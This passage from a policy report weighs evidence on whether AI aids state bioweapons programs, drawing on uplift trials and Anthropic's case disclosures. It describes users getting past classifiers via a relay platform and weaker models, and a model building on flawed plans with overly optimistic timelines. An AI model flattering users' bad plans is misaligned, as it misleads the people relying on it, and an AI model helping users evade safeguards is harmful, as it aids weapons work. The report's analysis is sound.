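With the known weapon, the novice's chance of success grows by the largest multiple, about 2.7 times, while the skilled team's grows by the most percentage points, about 24. The claims that novices gain most and that the middle gains most could therefore both be right about the same curve. People who say that experts gain most dispute the assumption that AI adds the same amount to everyone's *s*. They think it adds more for people with training and equipment.

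The state program gains only about one percentage point on the known weapon but 24 points on the harder one, where it sits in the middle of the curve. Wiblin made this point using the example of a kind of research that nobody has yet managed. Moulange generally agreed, though he thought the best academic laboratories might also be close enough to benefit.

A tiny percentage gain can therefore mean a large rise in the worst harm an actor could do. Moulange rejects the idea that nature has already produced the worst possible pathogens, and he fears that AI could take even Russia's program beyond anything seen before. In *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity*, Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) similarly expect states to gain less in relative terms, but think that modest improvements could matter more when a program also has specialists, unpublished data and automated laboratories.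 This reasoning is plausible but not based on measurements, and it does not address whether a government would want such a weapon.

### Trials with novices

Epoch AI, a research organisation, found that models had rapidly approached perfect scores on most public multiple-choice tests of biological risk. Those tests can no longer distinguish between strong models, and they never measured what a person could do with one. Trials with human participants come closer to measuring that.

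The largest laboratory trial gives little support to the idea that AI turns novices into capable virologists. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) followed 153 people with little laboratory experience for eight weeks. Of these, 77 were randomly assigned to use leading AI models and the internet, and 76 the internet alone. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory, but no teacher or written procedures. Their five tasks together resembled the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus was harmless. The models ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous answers.

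Four people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five people without it (6.6%). But a larger share of the AI group succeeded at 21 of the 22 steps that Hong and colleagues tracked. For example, 69% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, and the AI group did so about six days sooner.

Because so few people finished, the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. Even if AI had doubled the number of successes from five to ten, the groups would have been too small to distinguish that from luck. When Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in a statistical model, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So a modest benefit is quite possible and a huge one is unlikely, at least with the models of mid-2025. Both groups named YouTube as their most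 helpful resource, and the participants with AI thought AI was less useful in week eight than in week two.

Novices gain much more on tasks they can finish at a computer. The roughly fourfold gain in accuracy over internet search came from *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), which recruited ten people from fields such as English and philosophy, and 47 people with technical backgrounds who could program. Chan and colleagues warn against directly comparing numbers from such different studies, but the difference makes sense because getting a correct answer on a screen doesn't require steady hands or keeping cells alive for a week.

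Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) describes a trial in which participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while others also had a version of Claude without its safeguards. Each group had eight to ten people, and the consultancy Deloitte graded the plans, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025). People using Claude Opus 4 scored about two and a half times as high as the internet group, and their plans contained substantially fewer critical failures. Anthropic presented the result as a warning about non-experts, but noted that a written plan does not test hands-on skill, access to materials or persistence.

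In 2024, Anthropic ran a small laboratory pilot in which eight people did fairly basic tasks. Anthropic saw no benefit from AI, but everyone did surprisingly well, including the people with only the internet. It took this as a sign that hands-on skill might be less of an obstacle than many experts had suggested. The later trial by Hong and colleagues is evidence against this for harder work, because about 94% of participants failed to complete the core tasks.

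### Trials with experts

In early 2024, OpenAI published one of the few trials comparing experts with students. Fifty biologists with doctorates and 50 students answered questions about planning a biological attack, with or without GPT-4. The overall effect was mild at most and not statistically significant. GPT-4 raised the experts' accuracy by 0.88 points out of ten and the students' by only 0.25. One would expect such a gap if expertise helps people use AI well, but differences this uncertain could be due to chance, and GPT-4 is now a very old model.

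Later models produced clearer gains. In the trial for Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) on Claude Opus 4.5, people with doctorate-level training scored 1.97 times as high with the model as with the internet alone. Moulange relies heavily on this result and says it came very close to a danger level Anthropic had set in advance. His reading may be too alarming, because experts using the next model, Claude Opus 4.6, still made far more critical errors than the limit Anthropic had chosen. The larger gain with Opus 4 does not show that experts benefit less, because the tasks and models were different.

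By June 2026 Anthropic was testing small teams for its system card on Claude Mythos 5. It asked five teams, each with a biologist with a doctorate, someone with operational experience and a skilled AI user, to plan a catastrophic biological attack. The teams reported moderate to high uplift at most stages, with the least in acquisition and production. Every plan had critical gaps. In a chemical trial, seven chemists with doctorates used the model while three had only the internet. The model helped, but the plans ran into problems of scale that it could not solve. Unlike a lone attacker, a government with factories and production engineers could supply much of what these plans lacked.

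In one harmless exercise, six biologists with doctorates, each paired with an AI specialist, had 16 hours to design a way of protecting a crop from an engineered disease. Three of the teams included specialists in plant disease, but two of the other three teams beat all of them on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that the work would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

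Anthropic repeated the exercise with Mythos 5.1 in September, using five biologists, and this time the specialists ranked slightly higher. The graders still could not reliably tell which plans came from specialists. With only five or six teams, one unusually good team can reverse the result, so neither ranking is very reliable.

The estimate of time saved may matter more to a state than the ranking. If 72.5 days of work took two days, AI made it about 36 times faster. A weapons program would speed up by far less, because AI doesn't make cells grow faster or field tests shorter. Suppose desk work takes up a fifth of a program's time and AI makes all of it 36 times faster. The program would then take 0.8 + 0.2/36, or about 81%, of its original time.

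The Soviet Union's engineered strains took roughly 18 years, from the order to expand the program at the end of 1971 to about 1990. On this assumption, they would have taken about 14 and a half years and arrived while the program was still at full strength. If desk work took up half the time, they would have taken about nine years. Both fractions are guesses, and the 72.5 days is an estimate because Anthropic did not time a team without AI.

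By June, Anthropic had dropped its February view that its models could not yet help well-resourced groups with novel weapons. It concluded that Mythos 5 "can likely accelerate well-resourced expert teams" and materially improve their chances. In the chemical tests, people with more expertise also benefited more from the model.

The September results were less dramatic. Anthropic asked experts to rate the help they got from Mythos 5.1 from 0 to 4. The biologists' median rating was 2, meaning it saves an expert meaningful time and fills gaps in neighbouring fields. Two chemists rated its help as equal to a knowledgeable specialist's, and a third gave it 0. No expert in these tests has yet given a model a 4, the rating for insights that few people could provide. Users who knew how to challenge the model's recommendations caught more of its errors, while others carried the errors into their plans.

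MCNAIR, an outside group that reviewed Anthropic's decision on Mythos 5.1, objects that the decision may rest on fewer than ten experts, with only three for chemistry. The objection is fair, but it equally weakens the evidence that models help experts and the evidence that they don't.

These tests give less support to the fear that AI will increase the worst harm a state could do. Reviewers found that both Mythos models rarely produced anything new. Chan and colleagues add that no published study has shown AI designing a novel human pathogen that then worked in a laboratory. Specialised biological design tools may change that before chatbots do. For now, there is better evidence that AI could save a state program time than that it could help one develop a more harmful weapon.

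### What held earlier programs back

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014) compares the American and Soviet programs with the smaller efforts of Iraq, South Africa and Aum Shinrikyo to explain why well-funded programs still struggled. She argues that besides materials, funding and written instructions, a program needs people with the right practical skills and an organisation that lets them work together for years. AI seems likely to lower some of the obstacles she identifies much more than others.

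The best-known obstacle is tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. A Soviet plant in Kazakhstan, for example, had instructions for an existing weapon but needed several years and the help of experienced staff from elsewhere before it could produce the weapon.

AI can already supply some of this knowledge. On a test of laboratory troubleshooting, the best model in early 2025 scored 43.8%, while virologists answering questions in their own fields scored 22.1%. But diagnosing a failed experiment from a description is only part of the skill, because someone still has to notice the problem and then repeat the work correctly. A trained scientist moving to an unfamiliar technique can do both, so AI probably lowers this barrier more for a program's staff than for a beginner.

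Lalitha Sundaram, a biosecurity researcher at Cambridge, describes a related limit called "absorptive capacity", an organisation's ability to take in new knowledge and use it. She thinks the usefulness of AI depends on both this capacity and the stage of the work, and she sees the move from a design to physical testing as a significant obstacle. She also expects automation and standard methods to reduce the need for tacit knowledge, which would help novices too.

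Secrecy is the next barrier. A covert program divides its staff into small groups that know little about one another's work, so people repeat mistakes that a colleague has already corrected. A scientist who isn't allowed to ask that colleague could ask a model instead. The model could draw on published literature but not on the colleague's unpublished results. A program could load its secret files into a model that it runs itself, but that would put in one place the secrets it had tried to keep apart.

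The company that runs a commercial model may keep a record of users' questions, which is a problem for anyone who wants secrecy. Governments can avoid this more easily than most terrorists by running a capable model on their own computers.

AI seems to help least with poor management. Experts who tested Mythos 5.1 rated it very strong at logistics and other high-level planning, so it could take over some of the routine work of running a program. But bad managers in earlier programs often caused trouble by demanding quick results or discouraging bad news. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 tended to build on whatever plan a user supplied, even when it had noticed flaws, and to give overly optimistic timelines. An impatient leader like Aum's Shoko Asahara might have received a more detailed version of his bad idea, and an official who feared Saddam Hussein might have welcomed an optimistic timeline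 to pass on.

AI offers more to a team that has lost people or never had the right ones. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley stresses that much of a program's knowledge belongs to the group and disappears when members leave or rival units stop cooperating. The crop exercises suggest that a generalist with a good model can cover for a missing specialist on some paper tasks. A mid-tier state with competent scientists but few leading experts would benefit most from this. The Soviet Union employed thousands of scientists and had less need of a substitute. But a model that covers for one specialist doesn't replace what a group learns by working together in the same laboratory for five years.

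Most of these barriers come from working in an organisation. A lone attacker has no rival units, managers or colleagues to keep secrets from. This person lacks practical skill, equipment and time, and the evidence from novices suggests that AI does little to improve practical skill and nothing to provide equipment. A state program has more problems that a model could ease, which is a reason to expect AI to help it in more ways, though not necessarily by a larger amount.

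### What nobody has tested

The most important missing trial would follow a well-funded team for months, with its own laboratory, its own data and a model it had learned to use. The published trials with experts lasted hours or days and ended with a written plan. The only large trial to last weeks used novices working alone. No published trial seems to have given trained biologists a laboratory and compared those with AI to those without it.

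Two-day exercises may understate what a state could gain from AI, because a team with months to work could learn which of a model's answers to trust, check its designs and recover from its mistakes. They may also overstate the gain, because a plan that impresses graders might fail in practice. Anthropic notes that AI tends to do worse in real work than on well-defined tests, and the company could not check in a laboratory whether the biological designs from its Mythos 5 trials would work.

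The Biological Weapons Convention prohibits running the missing trial with a real weapon. Researchers could instead follow teams doing ordinary vaccine or drug development for a year, give AI to only some of them, and record how long each stage took and how often it failed. This would show how much AI speeds up skilled laboratory work, but it would not reproduce the secrecy and fear inside a weapons program, which Ben Ouagrham-Gormley considers a major reason such programs fail.

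## What is known about state-linked weapons work that used commercial AI?

Researchers with apparent links to governments and militaries have used commercial AI models to write weapons software and to plan biological research that could also serve a weapons program. No public evidence shows that any of them used AI to make a biological weapon. Most of what is known comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*, published on 10 September 2026. It covers accounts that Anthropic investigated between December 2025 and August 2026, including five biological and six conventional weapons cases.

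Unlike the volunteers in uplift trials, these people were doing their own work, often with their own equipment and colleagues. But nobody knows how they would have done without Claude, so the cases can't measure uplift. The cases do show what these people want from AI and how Anthropic's safeguards performed.

### The five biological cases

All five cases involved working scientists. Anthropic withheld their names, institutions and countries, and does not assert that any of them meant harm.

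| Research | Apparent link to a state | Help from Claude | What the classifiers did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus | Work planned at a military research institute | Editing of later research materials | Blocked the original grant application |
| Bird flu | A credible institution, but no stated government link | Study planning, data analysis and editing | Kept the researcher on Anthropic's weakest models |
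| Orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox | A state-associated disease laboratory | A complete grant application | Allowed it |
| Animal venoms | A state-supported research program | A catalogue of venom molecules and software to redesign them | Allowed nearly all of it |
| Toxins and a viral protein | A national research program | Computer redesign of toxins, and progress reports | Allowed nearly all of it |

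The classifiers worked best when a request was openly about making a virus more dangerous. The chikungunya application proposed gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties. The applicants seemed to be civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military institute, so Anthropic investigated further. It found that dozens of life scientists in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude had access to AI models through an online platform. Many were virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions.

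In May, Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the platform, but the operator was back within days. The platform also used other companies' models for requests that Claude would refuse. The chikungunya project continued after the classifier stopped the first request, and Claude later helped to edit written material from it.

The bird flu researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. The classifiers blocked this work on stronger models, so the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5. Anthropic thinks the help was mostly clerical. That is plausible, but someone who kept using Claude for weeks presumably found it useful, and saving time on routine work seems to be one of the main benefits of AI for experts. Anthropic also thinks the research group probably had samples of the virus, which a novice would struggle to get.

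The classifiers did not block the work in the other three cases. The orthopoxvirus grant application proposed to study how these viruses evade the immune system and to weaken them, a normal aim of vaccine research. Claude Opus 5 drafted the full application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. This probably saved a lot of work, although a grant application is only an early step toward a finished experiment.

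The stated aims of the venom and toxin projects were mostly medical, such as finding new painkillers. Anthropic's classifiers worked as designed, but they were designed for novices and known weapons. This is the clearest evidence so far for the complaint that safeguards built for amateurs don't cover state scientists. Anthropic banned the accounts in these two cases, citing the use of Claude from a country it does not serve. Scientists in a permitted country could have done the same research without breaking that rule.

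Anthropic chose the cases because they were notable, so they aren't a typical sample. In a broader search, it reviewed 30 days of activity linked to "adversarial state institutions" and found about 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, though some had notable dual-use potential. McPhillips's CNN report, *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*, describes all 35 as involving potentially concerning activity, which overstates the result.

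The 35 efforts show that scientists at these institutions use Claude, but they can't show that states misuse it more than anyone else does, because Anthropic published no comparable figure for allied governments' laboratories or for private individuals.

### Why a request does not reveal its purpose

Anthropic compares its problem to Biopreparat, where many scientists were not told what their work was for. A scientist in a similar program today could honestly tell Claude that a project was vaccine research and be wrong about how the government planned to use the results, so asking users about their intentions would not catch this person.

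Anthropic writes that most of Biopreparat's researchers assumed they were doing basic or defensive science. This claim rests largely on former employees' own accounts, so it is less certain than it sounds, but the comparison still holds if only some of the scientists were deceived.

Anthropic also argues that users who openly state a wish to do harm are usually unsophisticated, because capable ones hide it. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Volz in the New York Times report *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* that nobody announces a plan to kill everybody "in a comic book kind of way". This is probably true, but it means that an innocent-looking request could come equally well from a vaccine laboratory or a weapons laboratory. Anthropic therefore has to rely on other signs, some of which are weaker evidence than they appear.

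Hiding one's location is weak evidence of weapons work. Anthropic doesn't allow use from China, Iran or Russia, so anyone there who wants to use Claude has to hide where they are, even for breast cancer research. A link to a military institute is a better reason for concern, but many armies do defensive research, as the US Army did in the laboratory where Bruce Ivins worked. Armies also have reason to study chikungunya, because soldiers posted to the tropics can catch it.

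The toxin researcher's behaviour is harder to explain. This person told Claude to keep the descriptions of a bacterial toxin and some viral proteins vague in quarterly progress reports. Anthropic's ban on certain countries doesn't explain that request, though fear of rival scientists might.

A hypothetical example shows how much disguised work should raise an investigator's suspicion. Suppose that 2% of such projects secretly serve a weapons program, and that half of those disguise what they are working on, compared with 5% of innocent projects. Out of 1,000 projects, 10 weapons projects and 49 innocent ones would then disguise their work. A disguised project would have about a 17% chance of serving a weapons program, which is more than eight times the starting figure but still means that most disguised projects are innocent.

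A company could reasonably close an account at a 17% probability, because a mistake would deny an innocent scientist access to one product. A government would need much stronger evidence to accuse another government of breaking the Biological Weapons Convention.

### Weapons software in China and Russia

The purpose is clearer in the conventional weapons cases, because software for steering a missile or suppressing air defences has an obvious military use. Anthropic describes three cases in China, two in Russia and one in Yemen.

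In the Chinese case with the clearest link to a state, a defence researcher used Claude to build software for jamming radar and deciding which air defences to attack first. The researcher's account pointed to institutions including the People's Liberation Army's Academy of Military Sciences. Partway through the project, the researcher changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including air bases and a command bunker.

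Another user, apparently connected to a Chinese defence manufacturer, worked on a system to intercept torpedoes. Claude helped write a technical proposal of more than 200 pages, then criticised it in the role of a hostile reviewer so the user could improve the next draft. The third Chinese user led a small team that collected public information on foreign microwave weapons and wrote briefings for senior officials.

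In one of the Russian cases, a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find suppliers and draft paperwork for goods with both civilian and military uses. Anthropic found this activity especially hard to detect because each request looked like ordinary business. A covert biological program would want similar help, since Iraq and South Africa both relied on civilian fronts to buy equipment.

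The people writing weapons software already had expertise and access to hardware. They used Claude for coding and documents, which fits the evidence from trials that AI helps most when the user can act on its advice. Anthropic believes Claude shortened some of this work, but the company had no similar team working without AI for comparison.

Anthropic's companion study, *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026), tested whether models could write software to steer a simulated drone into a vehicle. Against a parked, brightly coloured car, Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 80% of launches and Kimi K3, a Chinese model whose weights anyone can download, in 15%. No model could reliably hit a camouflaged or evasive vehicle.

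These were simulations, and real hardware would add other problems. But they suggest that a military user banned by Anthropic would still have access to AI, though of lower quality. The researcher working on air defences was already running another model on an internal network alongside Claude.

### Is the Yemeni missile cell a state program?

In one of the six cases, a group in northern Yemen was working on three missile programs, including one for a missile with an intended range of more than 2,000 kilometres. Its members ran several copies of Claude at once in place of human software engineers. One copy wrote code, another did research, and a third checked the first one's work. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of their requests, but not all.

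The group test-fired a guided rocket. The test seems to have failed, because within hours the group was asking Claude what had gone wrong. Anthropic has no evidence that the group fielded a working weapon. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the group had already built simulation tools that run without Claude.

Anthropic doesn't name the group, but Volz and McPhillips both conclude from the details that it was the Houthis, the Iran-backed movement that took Yemen's capital in 2014. The Houthis have run ministries, courts and tax offices across much of northern Yemen for years. Most governments recognise a rival Yemeni government, and the United States designated the Houthis a terrorist organisation in 2025.

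If the reporting is accurate, the cell was a state program only if the Houthi authorities count as a government or Iran was directing or paying for the work. Diplomatic recognition settles the first question for some legal purposes, but what a group controls is a much better guide to what it can do with AI. The Houthis resemble a small state more than a terrorist cell in two respects. They can build and launch missiles without interference from local police, an advantage that Iraq had and Aum Shinrikyo lacked. They also hold cities and ports that an enemy can bomb, so they have something to lose.

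In the second Russian case, it is unclear whether the state paid for the work. A small team was building a swarm of attack drones that could choose targets, including people, and detonate without a human decision. Anthropic judged that they were probably freelancers, not a state entity, and they used eight of their nine accounts only for ordinary freelance work. But team members had ties to a regional university and claimed to have received money from Russia's Ministry of Defence. Anthropic could not verify the payment, but if the ministry did pay for the drones, this was a state program run by freelancers.

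Neither group was working on biological or chemical weapons, and skill with missile software is weak evidence of skill with viruses. But the cases do cast doubt on dividing attackers into governments that have laboratories and terrorists who don't.

### How far to trust Anthropic's account

Outsiders cannot check most of the biological evidence because Anthropic does not name the scientists or their laboratories. Anthropic says that naming them could expose them to harm, which is a good reason to withhold the names when it can't tell whether the scientists did anything wrong. But without names, independent biologists cannot look up a group's publications or judge whether its project was normal for its field.

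Anthropic also has an interest in what readers conclude. It argues that the only safe way to offer advanced biological abilities is through trusted access programs for vetted users, a policy it already follows with some models. It competes with Chinese AI companies and, in the same publication, accuses several of them of copying Claude. Stories about dangerous people seeking out Claude advertise its capabilities.

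Anthropic's account is more credible for including embarrassing details that the company had reason to leave out. It admits that a banned operator returned within days, and that Claude wrote much of the code that helped the platform send biology questions elsewhere.

Three months earlier, *Anthropic, Please Don't Ruin Bio* (2026), an anonymous biologist's guest post for Cremieux Recueil, had criticized Anthropic's approach. The biologist accused the company of fear-mongering and argued that, because all technology is dual-use, Anthropic should have to show that AI's harms in biology are unusually large compared with its benefits. The September cases answer part of this criticism, because they show that scientists at state-linked institutions do seek out Claude for sensitive work. But they don't settle how the harms compare with the benefits, since none of the cases ended in known harm and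 Anthropic did not estimate how much useful research its restrictions prevent.

Two former officials who read the findings before publication were much more certain than Anthropic. Andrew Weber, who oversaw biological defence at the Pentagon under President Obama, told Volz that the findings were "chilling examples of state-sponsored biological weapons developers" using leading models. Susan Monarez, a former director of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, saw the findings as real-world evidence that bad actors were trying to improve their chances of building dangerous pathogens.

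Klein was more careful about the chikungunya project. He said Anthropic did not know whether anyone meant to turn the research into a weapon, but that such work at a military institution was concerning. Weber may have good reasons for his view that are unknown to Anthropic, but the published cases do not establish it. Weber also said that Russia, China and North Korea are all developing prohibited biological weapons, a stronger claim about China than the State Department has made.

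Some press coverage also went further than Anthropic did. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic sounds alarm on AI models being misused to develop biological weapons* said that researchers had used the models to develop such weapons. NBC News more accurately reported, in a passage quoted by the progressive news site Common Dreams, that in each case Anthropic suspected a government or military link, or found that the researchers had deliberately hidden who or where they were, or both. Common Dreams also quotes Democratic congressman Greg Casar, who objected that the public depends on companies to block these weapons "voluntarily".

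Anthropic can only investigate requests that reach Claude, though it occasionally sees more than a user intended. According to McPhillips, someone believed to be linked to the Chinese military was using what they thought was Kimi for surveillance work, but the requests were going to Claude. A careful weapons program that ran a downloaded model on its own computers would never appear in Anthropic's data. The published cases therefore probably overrepresent people who were careless, or who wanted the best model badly enough to risk being seen.

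### What OpenAI and Google have disclosed

Anthropic knew of no company that had previously published evidence of its products being misused in ways that could support biological weapons. OpenAI and Google have reported on state-linked users for years, but mostly on hacking, propaganda and spying.

OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* describes a Chinese company that apparently tried to influence public opinion on behalf of provincial governments. In October, OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* covered Russian and Iranian influence campaigns that used fake journalists and a fake think tank.

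Google's disclosures come somewhat closer to weapons work. Iran International's *Google says Iran-backed hackers use its Gemini AI for research* reported in January 2025 that Iranian state-backed users had used Google's chatbot to research foreign defence organisations. A later review by Google found that government-backed groups from North Korea, Iran, China and Russia were using AI for technical research and to choose targets. This was preparation for hacking and espionage, which is far from designing weapons. Ynetnews' *Google*, on the company's September 2026 findings, again describes hacking and influence operations.

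In September, Google described someone who wanted to write a bioweapon guide. That person looks more like the amateur in the terrorist-centred model than a scientist at a state laboratory.

The Decoder's *Hundreds asked ChatGPT for poison and bioweapon recipes* summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. Hundreds of people reportedly asked ChatGPT how to make biological weapons or poisons after the summer of 2025, and some received instructions that OpenAI staff thought a high-school biology student could follow. Many of the users may have been curious or testing the model. OpenAI suspended the accounts, but the public learned about them from the press.

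The ChatGPT users and Anthropic's 35 research efforts are not comparable, because they were found by searching for different things. A company that looks for openly dangerous questions will mostly find amateurs, while one that looks at accounts linked to foreign state institutions will find state scientists.

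## Would AI make governments more willing to build or use such weapons?

AI probably won't lead many governments to start biological weapons programs, because few governments have ever found these weapons useful. AI could matter more to the few governments that already have programs, especially if they want to carry out small attacks that are hard to trace.

### Which countries have programs now?

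The most detailed public findings come from the U.S. State Department (2025), whose April report covers other countries' compliance with arms control treaties in 2024. The department accuses Russia and North Korea of violating the Biological Weapons Convention, but its findings on Iran and China are weaker.

| Country | US finding | The country's position | What it has declared under the BWC |
|---|---|---|---|
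| Russia | "maintains an offensive biological warfare program" | It has carried out the treaty in full | Yearly reports that leave out its military sites |
| North Korea | "has an offensive BW program" | It had nothing relevant to report | One report, in 1990 |
| Iran | "has not abandoned its intention" to research agents for offensive purposes | It has done only some defensive studies | Two incomplete reports since 2011 |
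| China | Research with possible weapons uses "raises concerns" about compliance | It complies and never had an active program | Yearly reports that leave out its work on marine toxins |

The department adds that it doesn't know whether Iran's leadership has ordered anyone to keep open the option of making weapons. It believes China had an offensive program from the 1950s until at least the late 1980s. For recent years, it cites only research by Chinese military institutions, mostly on toxins.

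These biological findings mention AI only under China, which the department says "probably is capable of using publicly available" AI tools to advance work with weapons applications. The Washington Times (2025) made a much stronger claim, reporting that China's military "is using artificial intelligence as part of the effort".

The accused governments deny wrongdoing. Russia told other members of the treaty that it had "consistently implemented all its provisions in full", and accused Ukraine of running a military biological program with the Pentagon's support. According to the Arms Control Association's *Chemical and Biological Weapons Status at a Glance*, China denies both past and present wrongdoing.

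Outsiders can check very little of this. BWC members are supposed to exchange information about their biological research every year, but only a little over 110 of the 186 members did so for 2024, and nobody inspects what they submit. Readers can still notice omissions. Russia is spending millions of dollars on renovating a military virology centre at Sergiyev Posad that once worked on Soviet weapons, and has never mentioned the site in its reports. Satellite photographs can show new buildings there, but not what people do inside them. The UN secretary-general has a mechanism for investigating alleged use, but it can't help with a program whose weapons are never used.

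The US list has also changed. In 2005, according to the Arms Control Association, the State Department named Cuba and Syria alongside the present four as having or seeking biological weapons. Neither appears in the 2025 findings. The public record doesn't show whether the two countries gave up weapons or efforts to get them, or whether the earlier suspicion was wrong.

The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) gave a newer but less detailed account in its March annual threat assessment. It believes most states with chemical or biological programs developed the weapons for tactical uses such as targeted killings and special military operations. Some have also recently pursued large-scale battlefield weapons. If that is right, the typical state user of AI would be more like an intelligence service planning an assassination than an army planning to infect a city.

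### Could AI make the weapons more useful to armies?

The best-known argument that AI will change what governments want comes from Sandbrink (2023), a biosecurity researcher at Oxford. In *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse*, he distinguished chatbots from what he called biological design tools, AI systems trained on biological data that help design proteins or other biological agents. He expected chatbots mainly to spread existing abilities to more people, and design tools mainly to increase what sophisticated groups could do.

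He first considers why states left these weapons unused. The United States developed biological weapons in the 1960s but never included them in its war plans, because they didn't keep for long and might have harmed its own troops. Iraq, he suggests, held back in 1991 partly because it was unsure that its weapons would work. If design tools made agents more predictable and easier to confine to a chosen area or population, these objections would weaken and the weapons would become more attractive.

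Sandbrink called many of the risks he described speculative, and the design tools of 2023 could create only proteins with fairly simple functions. But in October 2026 the Arms Control Association's *Country Resources* noted that scientists writing in *Science* had used AI to design and make viable viruses with genomes not found in nature. Being able to make a viable virus does not mean being able to make one whose effects a general can predict.

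An army would also have to trust AI's prediction that a weapon will work. Commanders normally trust a weapon because someone has tested it, and a government can't easily run realistic tests of a banned weapon in secret. AI might reduce the number of tests a program needs, but an untested weapon is a poor basis for a war plan. The effects of contagious agents are even harder to test or predict, because their spread depends on how millions of people behave after the attack. Better design could therefore make non-contagious agents attractive to armies well before contagious ones.

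Greater predictability also does not reduce the risk of retaliation. A government that did not use its weapons because it feared a nuclear response would have the same reason not to use a better weapon.

### Would a smaller program have fewer defectors?

AI might also make governments more willing to run a secret program by reducing the number of people who know about it. Sandbrink comes close to this argument when he writes that the difficulty of coordinating large teams in secret limited the Soviet and Iraqi programs, and that AI able to do scientific work with little human input would probably help covert programs. He doesn't discuss defectors, but a program with fewer scientists would presumably have fewer people who might flee abroad or refuse to take part.

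The Soviet record gives a rough idea of the size of the effect. Biopreparat had about 9,000 scientists and engineers by Alibek's count, and roughly 18 years passed between the order to expand the program and Pasechnik's defection. That is one important defection in about 162,000 person-years of work, or in fewer person-years if the staff grew gradually. At the same rate, a program with 900 scientists would lose someone like Pasechnik about once every 180 years. One defection is far too little to establish a rate, but the comparison shows why a government might care how many scientists a program needs.

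The calculation also wrongly assumes that every scientist is equally likely to reveal the program. Pasechnik, Alibek and Iraq's Hussein Kamel all held senior posts before they defected. AI would replace junior scientists long before it replaced people like these, and most of Biopreparat's junior staff officially knew nothing about weapons. A program could therefore replace nine-tenths of its scientists with AI and still keep nearly everyone whose defection would matter.

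The argument that fewer people would object if governments used AI is even weaker, because Biopreparat used cover stories to keep a large staff working for almost two decades.

Most programs have been too small for the argument to make much difference. Glenn Cross and Seth Carus, who have both written histories of biological weapons programs, found that most had fewer than 100 staff. The more worrying possibility is that AI could let a program of that size do what used to take thousands of people. Cross and Carus say that intelligence agencies look for visible signs such as special units, training and exercises, and are largely unable to detect small covert programs. A government that could match the Soviet program's results with a small laboratory would have much less reason to fear exposure.

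### Has technology driven governments to build these weapons?

In *Is a biological weapons arms race on the horizon* (October 2025), Cross and Carus see little reason to expect such a race. They reject what they call technological determinism, the belief that governments will build a weapon because science has made it possible.

Their main evidence is the number of programs. About two dozen countries have had organised biological weapons programs since the start of the 20th century. Seven were pursuing them between the world wars, and the number active at once peaked at ten in the late 1970s. Today it would be four even if Iran and China were included. Biology has advanced greatly since the 1970s, so if technology were the main driver, the number should have risen.

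Most of the programs also achieved little. Cross and Carus think only the United States and the Soviet Union ever developed the ability to spread biological agents on a large scale. They note that little evidence of a military doctrine has come to light even in the Soviet case, so the armed forces may never have worked out how to use the weapons on a battlefield.

Several programs began because an influential scientist wanted one. Frederick Banting, who shared a Nobel Prize for the discovery of insulin, promoted biological weapons in Canada, as Shiro Ishii did in Japan and Wouter Basson in South Africa. These advocates rarely had more than a vague idea of how an army would use the weapons. American officials accepted poor intelligence about German work during the Second World War, but Cross and Carus think it was a justification for their program rather than its cause.

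This history is good evidence against a simple link between better biology and more weapons. But technology may still be a cause, because scientists can use its promise to argue for a weapons program. Ovchinnikov's pitch to the Soviet leadership depended on the promise of genetic engineering. An adviser seeking money from nervous defence officials today could make the same pitch about AI, whether or not the tools worked well.

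The decline in the number of programs is also less certain than it looks. Historians can count the programs of the 1970s because defectors, court cases and archives later exposed them, but today's count includes only programs that somebody already suspects. If intelligence agencies are as bad at finding small programs as Cross and Carus believe, part of the apparent decline may be due to programs that nobody has found yet.

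Cross and Carus make a stronger case about arms races. In a typical arms race, a country builds weapons because it fears that a rival is building them. Russia has spent years accusing the United States of running secret biological weapons programs, but Cross and Carus know of no country that started its own program in response. Biological weapons are also poorly suited to an arms race. Large programs have mostly relied on factories that could start production in a crisis, rather than on stockpiles that a rival could count and try to match, and a government can't easily deter anyone with a weapon it denies having.

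According to the U.S. Intelligence Community, adversary states probably keep offensive chemical and biological programs partly "because they perceive that the U.S. and its allies have these capabilities". Fear of rivals may therefore keep old programs going even if it rarely starts new ones. AI could add to that fear, because a rival's ordinary medical research would look more threatening if governments believed AI could quickly turn it into a weapon.

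Cross and Carus partly agree with Sandbrink. They think usefulness has probably mattered more than anything else in governments' decisions, and he argues that AI could make the weapons more useful. But they question whether AI is doing so, and call its effect on the threat "untested and unproven", particularly for people with little or moderate skill. Later trials show that AI gives some help with written plans, but none has shown that it can give an army a weapon it would want. For now, Cross and Carus have the better evidence, though all of it comes from a period when nobody had the tools that worried Sandbrink.

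### Imprecision and the taboo

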